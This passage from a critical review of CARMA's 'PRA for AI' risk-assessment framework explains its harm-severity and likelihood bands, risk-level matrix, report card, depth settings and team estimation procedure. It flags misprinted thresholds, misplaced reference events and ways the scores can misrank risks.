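| Starts from | System characteristics and impact domains | Representative scenarios | Factors that jointly determine the risk |
| Produces | Bands of severity and likelihood | A range for expected annual damage | The probability of crossing a risk threshold |
| Helps most with | Finding risks across many fields | Seeing which step of an attack to block | Combining evidence about related events |
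| Main difficulty | Judging how steps depend on each other | Choosing enough scenarios | Obtaining all the probabilities |

Bayesian networks need an extension to represent feedback loops, such as a separate copy of each variable for every time period, because their arrows may never lead back to where they started. Their probability tables also grow quickly. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to supply many of them. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile when data are so scarce.

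They leaned toward building several models and comparing the results. As Jackson and colleagues point out, two models may give different estimates of annual damage but still show that the same safeguard would reduce it most, which can be enough to make a decision. Assessors could also use the methods in sequence, starting with PRA for AI to find the most serious pathways and then building small Bayesian networks for those that share a cause. The hacking network needs only seven probabilities, four more than the version that assumes independence, and its result differs from that version's by a factor of 75.

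## Severity bands, likelihood bands and the final risk score

After tracing a pathway, assessors assign its harm one of six Harm Severity Levels (HSL) and its probability one of nine Likelihood Levels (LL). A table converts the pair into a Risk Level (RL) from 0 to 9.

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands because nobody has the data to justify an exact probability for an event that has never happened. An assessor who writes "0.037 percent" seems to know more than one who writes "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", even if both have the same evidence. Bands also save assessors the work of calculating a margin of error for every estimate.

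Nearly every likelihood band covers a factor of ten, however unsure the assessor is, so a single band can understate the uncertainty. If three steps in an estimate are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the result can span three bands, and an assessor who enters only one of them has to explain the rest of the uncertainty in writing. The authors leave formal error bars to future research.

### Harm Severity Levels

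The figures below are the minimum for each level. The paper's full table also describes political, environmental and social harms.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People unemployed for a year or more | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | Bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | Plane crash |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
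| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | Iraq War |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | World War II |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn a living | World War III |

The death thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The upper end of level $n$ is a product of Fibonacci numbers, starting with the eighth:

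$$\text{HSL}(n) = \text{Round}\left(\prod_{k=8}^{n+7} F_k\right)$$

The eighth Fibonacci number is 21, so HSL-1 ends at about 20 deaths. Multiplying 21 by the next Fibonacci number, 34, gives 714, which rounds to 700. Multiplying by 55, then 89, then 144 gives the remaining thresholds of about 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million.

The authors wanted bands that widen quickly because harm from AI can cascade through society. They chose the starting point to produce practical thresholds, so the Fibonacci sequence is a convenience and does not model how harm spreads. It also makes the scale coarser as severity increases. The upper limit of HSL-1 is 20 times its lower limit, while the upper limit of HSL-4 is almost 90 times its lower limit, so 50,000 deaths and 3 million deaths fall in the same level.

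The framework then converts deaths into other kinds of harm, apparently at $10 million and 300 lost jobs per death. At those rates, HSL-4 should start at $400 billion instead of $40 billion, and HSL-5 at about one billion lost jobs instead of 15,000. Both entries look like misprints. The second is obvious, since 15,000 is below the threshold for HSL-3, but an assessor who followed it would give a few factory closures the same severity level as World War II. The $400 trillion threshold for HSL-6 is also lower than the dollar rate implies, perhaps deliberately, because the implied $5,000 trillion would exceed the world's wealth.

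### Likelihood Levels and Risk Levels

This table gives the probability range for each LL and the RL for each combination.

| Likelihood | Probability | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
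| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | Below 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an assessor studies whether criminals could use an AI system to shut down a national power grid for several weeks in winter, killing about 100,000 people. The assessor puts the chance that the system has the necessary skill at 50 percent. If the system has it, there is a 2 percent chance that someone tries within a year, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt causes this much harm. Multiplying the three gives 5 in 10,000, which is LL-5. A harm of 100,000 deaths is HSL-4, so the scenario scores RL 5.

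The risk score depends on whether likelihood is measured per attempt or over the whole assessment period. In their main text, Wisakanto and colleagues define likelihood as the chance of the outcome during the assessment period, such as one year, but in a note to their table they describe it as the chance per attempt. If each attack on the grid has a 2 in 10,000 chance of success, and criminals make 1,000 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9998^{1000}$, or about 18 percent. The chance per attempt gives RL 5, while the chance per year gives RL 8. Assessors should use the chance over the period, because the danger to society depends on how often people try.

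The likelihood scale also has no band for probabilities between 1 in 1 trillion and 1 in 100 million. An assessor could score an HSL-6 event with a probability of 1 in 1 billion as RL 6 by rounding up to LL-1, or as RL 0 by rounding down to LL-0. This gap will seldom matter, because hardly anyone can estimate such small probabilities, but extending LL-1 downward would fix it.

A more practical problem concerns the everyday events that the paper offers as reference points. At least four are in the wrong band.

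| Event | Printed level | Actual probability | Correct level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | LL-7 | 1 in 128 | LL-6 |
| Two sixes on two dice, three times in a row | LL-6 | 1 in 46,656 | LL-4 |
| Straight flush in poker | LL-5 | About 1 in 72,000 | LL-4 |
| Four of a kind in poker | LL-4 | About 1 in 4,200 | LL-5 |

The two poker hands seem to be swapped. These mistakes are easy to correct, but they matter because assessors are supposed to judge a scenario by comparing it with the examples. An assessor who thought a disaster was about as likely as the dice rolls would score it two likelihood levels too high.

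### How well the scores rank risks

The power grid scenario has an expected toll of 50 deaths (100,000 deaths × 5 in 10,000). But the same table cell covers scenarios from 40,000 deaths at 1 in 10,000 to 3.5 million deaths at 1 in 1,000. Every scenario in the cell scores RL 5, although expected deaths range from 4 to 3,500, a factor of about 900.

Tables of this kind, called risk matrices, are common in industry but have well-known faults. Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they can give the same rating to very different risks, and can even rate the smaller of two risks higher. He found them least reliable when the worst events are also the rarest, which is often true of disasters.

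CARMA's table can give the higher score to the risk with fewer expected deaths. A 2 percent chance of 800 deaths scores RL 6, while a 9 in 10,000 chance of 3 million deaths scores RL 5, even though the second scenario has about 170 times as many expected deaths. Someone might reasonably give extra weight to catastrophes, but that would be a reason to score the second scenario higher.

Comparing the limits of every cell shows that a scenario scored at least four levels above another always has more expected deaths. When the difference is three levels or fewer, the ranking can be wrong. A developer can therefore use the scores to separate an urgent risk from a trivial one, but should go back to the underlying estimates when choosing between an RL 5 and an RL 6.

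Assessors can also inflate a score by pairing the severity of one outcome with the likelihood of another. For example, a system might have a 20 percent chance of killing 100 people and a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000. Each outcome scores RL 5. Combining the higher severity with the higher likelihood gives RL 8, even though nobody estimated a 20 percent chance of killing 100,000 people. The paper requires each likelihood to refer to a specific severity, but its instruction to document "the highest estimated HSL and LL" could lead assessors to make this mistake.

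### The report card

The workbook collects the scores in a report card, which shows the highest RL for each group of aspects and for the whole system. Wisakanto and colleagues use the maximum so that milder scenarios don't dilute the most serious ones, as they would in an average.

That is a good argument against averaging, but it doesn't rule out adding risks together, as nuclear analysts do for core damage frequency. Suppose a system has ten independent HSL-4 scenarios, each with a 5 percent chance of happening. Each scores RL 7, so the report card shows RL 7. The chance that at least one happens is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percent, which would score RL 8.

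Taking the maximum also makes the score depend on how assessors divide up their scenarios. A single HSL-4 scenario with a 20 percent chance scores RL 8, but ten narrower versions with a 2 percent chance each score only RL 7. Even if a developer eliminated nine of the ten scenarios in the first example, the report card would still show RL 7.

Simply adding up the risks would count some of them several times, because the hazard search deliberately finds some hazards more than once and many pathways share causes. This is a better reason to avoid addition, although the authors don't give it. The workbook partly makes up for the missing total with a second output, the Tallied Risk Matrix, which shows how many scenarios fall into each combination of severity and likelihood. If ten scenarios fall into one cell, a reader can at least see that and ask whether they are independent.

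The report card can also sort scenarios by six kinds of damage to society:

- erosion of the social fabric
- unraveling of the economic system
- failure of critical infrastructure
- breakdown of governance
- environmental breakdown
- disintegration of public health

The power grid scenario would count toward critical infrastructure and perhaps public health. Assessors can replace these categories with others, such as those in a regulation. The authors concede that the sorting relies heavily on judgment.

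### Depth settings

Assessors choose one of eleven depth settings, called Assessment Maturity Levels (AML), before they start. These four show the range.

| Setting | What assessors score | Interactions between aspects | Propagation operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML-010 | Ten aspect groups | No | No |
| AML-120 | Ten aspect groups, considering the aspects in each | Yes | No |
| AML-210 | Each of the 61 aspects | No | No |
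| AML-221 | Each of the 61 aspects | Yes | Yes |

CARMA recommends AML-120 for a standard assessment. The setting affects the score as well as the workload, because a deeper search usually finds more scenarios, and each new one can raise the maximum but never lower it. A developer who examined a model more thoroughly could therefore get a worse report card than a competitor who did less. To make this visible, each assessment has a code that gives its setting, the workbook version and whether a team or one person did it. The report card also has separate columns for risks found through interactions and propagation operators.

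### Recording assumptions and settling disagreements

For every score, assessors must log the steps of the pathway, their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, possible biases, and how the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. For the power grid, the assessor would explain why they estimate a 2 percent chance that someone tries. They would also note that a 10 percent chance would raise the scenario's probability to 25 in 10,000 and its score to RL 6.

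Assessors also record the system's version, the assessment period and how much access they had. When they finish, they save a dated copy of the log so a later reviewer can see what they believed at the time.

CARMA strongly recommends working in teams. Members first make their own estimates, and if these differ significantly, they compare their reasons and revise. The procedure is based on the Delphi technique, a way of collecting expert opinions over several rounds. Members don't have to agree, and the team keeps the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

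Using the highest estimate is meant to avoid underestimating risks. Australian government guidance on AI, *Inherent risk assessment*, has a similar rule for cases of uncertainty or disagreement. However, using the highest estimate tends to produce higher scores when teams are larger. Suppose each member has an independent 20 percent chance of placing a scenario one band too high, and nobody changes their estimate after discussion. The final estimate is then too high 36 percent of the time for a team of two and 67 percent of the time for a team of five. If the report card also showed the range of estimates, readers could see how much the team disagreed.

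### Evidence that the method works

The evidence so far consists mainly of comments from experts. While developing the framework, Wisakanto and colleagues consulted specialists in risk assessment and high-risk industries. These reviewers liked how the framework breaks up complex scenarios, documents uncertainty and traces pathways in both directions. They also asked for assessors to do calibration exercises before they begin. The procedure seems to make sense to people who know the field, but their comments can't establish that the scores are accurate.

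CARMA released an early version of the workbook, 0.9.1-alpha, in November 2024. PRA for AI's workbook page gave June 2025 as the date for the next version and a detailed case study of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses). As of December 2026, neither seems to have appeared, and no one seems to have published a complete assessment of a real system or tested whether two teams reach the same scores.

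The lack of use is not unique to CARMA. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the application of established risk methods to the most advanced AI as "comparatively limited". Wisakanto and Mallah are among its co-authors.

Studies of other scoring systems give some idea of how well two teams might agree. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people used a detailed rubric to answer specific questions about each threat, and the researchers calculated a severity band from their answers. The calculated band matched the original in 111 of 120 cases.

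Agreement was lower in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), where two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 percent of 30 cases but differed by more than one level only once. Most disagreements arose when a document described a control but the assessors had no direct evidence of it. Assessors using PRA for AI will often lack direct evidence too, especially for the later steps of a pathway.

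*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that three experts who evaluated mental health AI scored almost exactly 0 for agreement on both the likelihood and severity of harm, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and the differences reflected their clinical approaches rather than random error. PRA for AI gives assessors firmer reference points, such as numbers of deaths, but they still have to make the same kind of judgment.

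CARMA could test this by giving two teams the same written scenarios and comparing their scores before any discussion. A harder test would have each team find its own scenarios, since how the teams search for hazards could affect the results more than how they score them.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the scores were right. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but the worst AI disasters, which risk models are meant to help prevent, have not happened. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest testing parts of a model. For the power grid, researchers could test how often people using AI break into a simulated control system, which would help check the 5 percent chance that an attempt succeeds.

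### The limits the authors admit

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the estimates are subjective, that another team may not reproduce them exactly, and that nobody can properly validate estimates for rare events. In their own comparison of methods, they rate PRA low for objectivity. They also note that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, which casts doubt on the lower half of the likelihood scale.

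They reply that an explicit rough estimate helps a decision-maker more than an unexplained feeling that something is plausible. This is convincing when the estimates are used for discussion. Two assessors who both call an attack "unlikely" may never notice that one means a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000. If they give the numbers, they know that they disagree and can look for the reason.

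The reply is weaker when a score triggers a decision. CARMA suggests that Risk Levels could act as thresholds for requiring safeguards or halting deployment. A company or regulator using them this way needs to know that RL 7 means roughly the same thing whoever assigned it, and writing down the reasons doesn't guarantee that.

An assessment also takes a lot of time and expertise, and the deeper settings may be too expensive for a small organization or too slow for an urgent decision. Assessors outside the company may be unable to see how a model works or test it with further training, while those inside may have reasons to want a low score. Keeping the highest estimate helps only if someone on the team is willing to give a high one. Outside reviewers could look for suspicious assumptions in the log if the company lets them read it.
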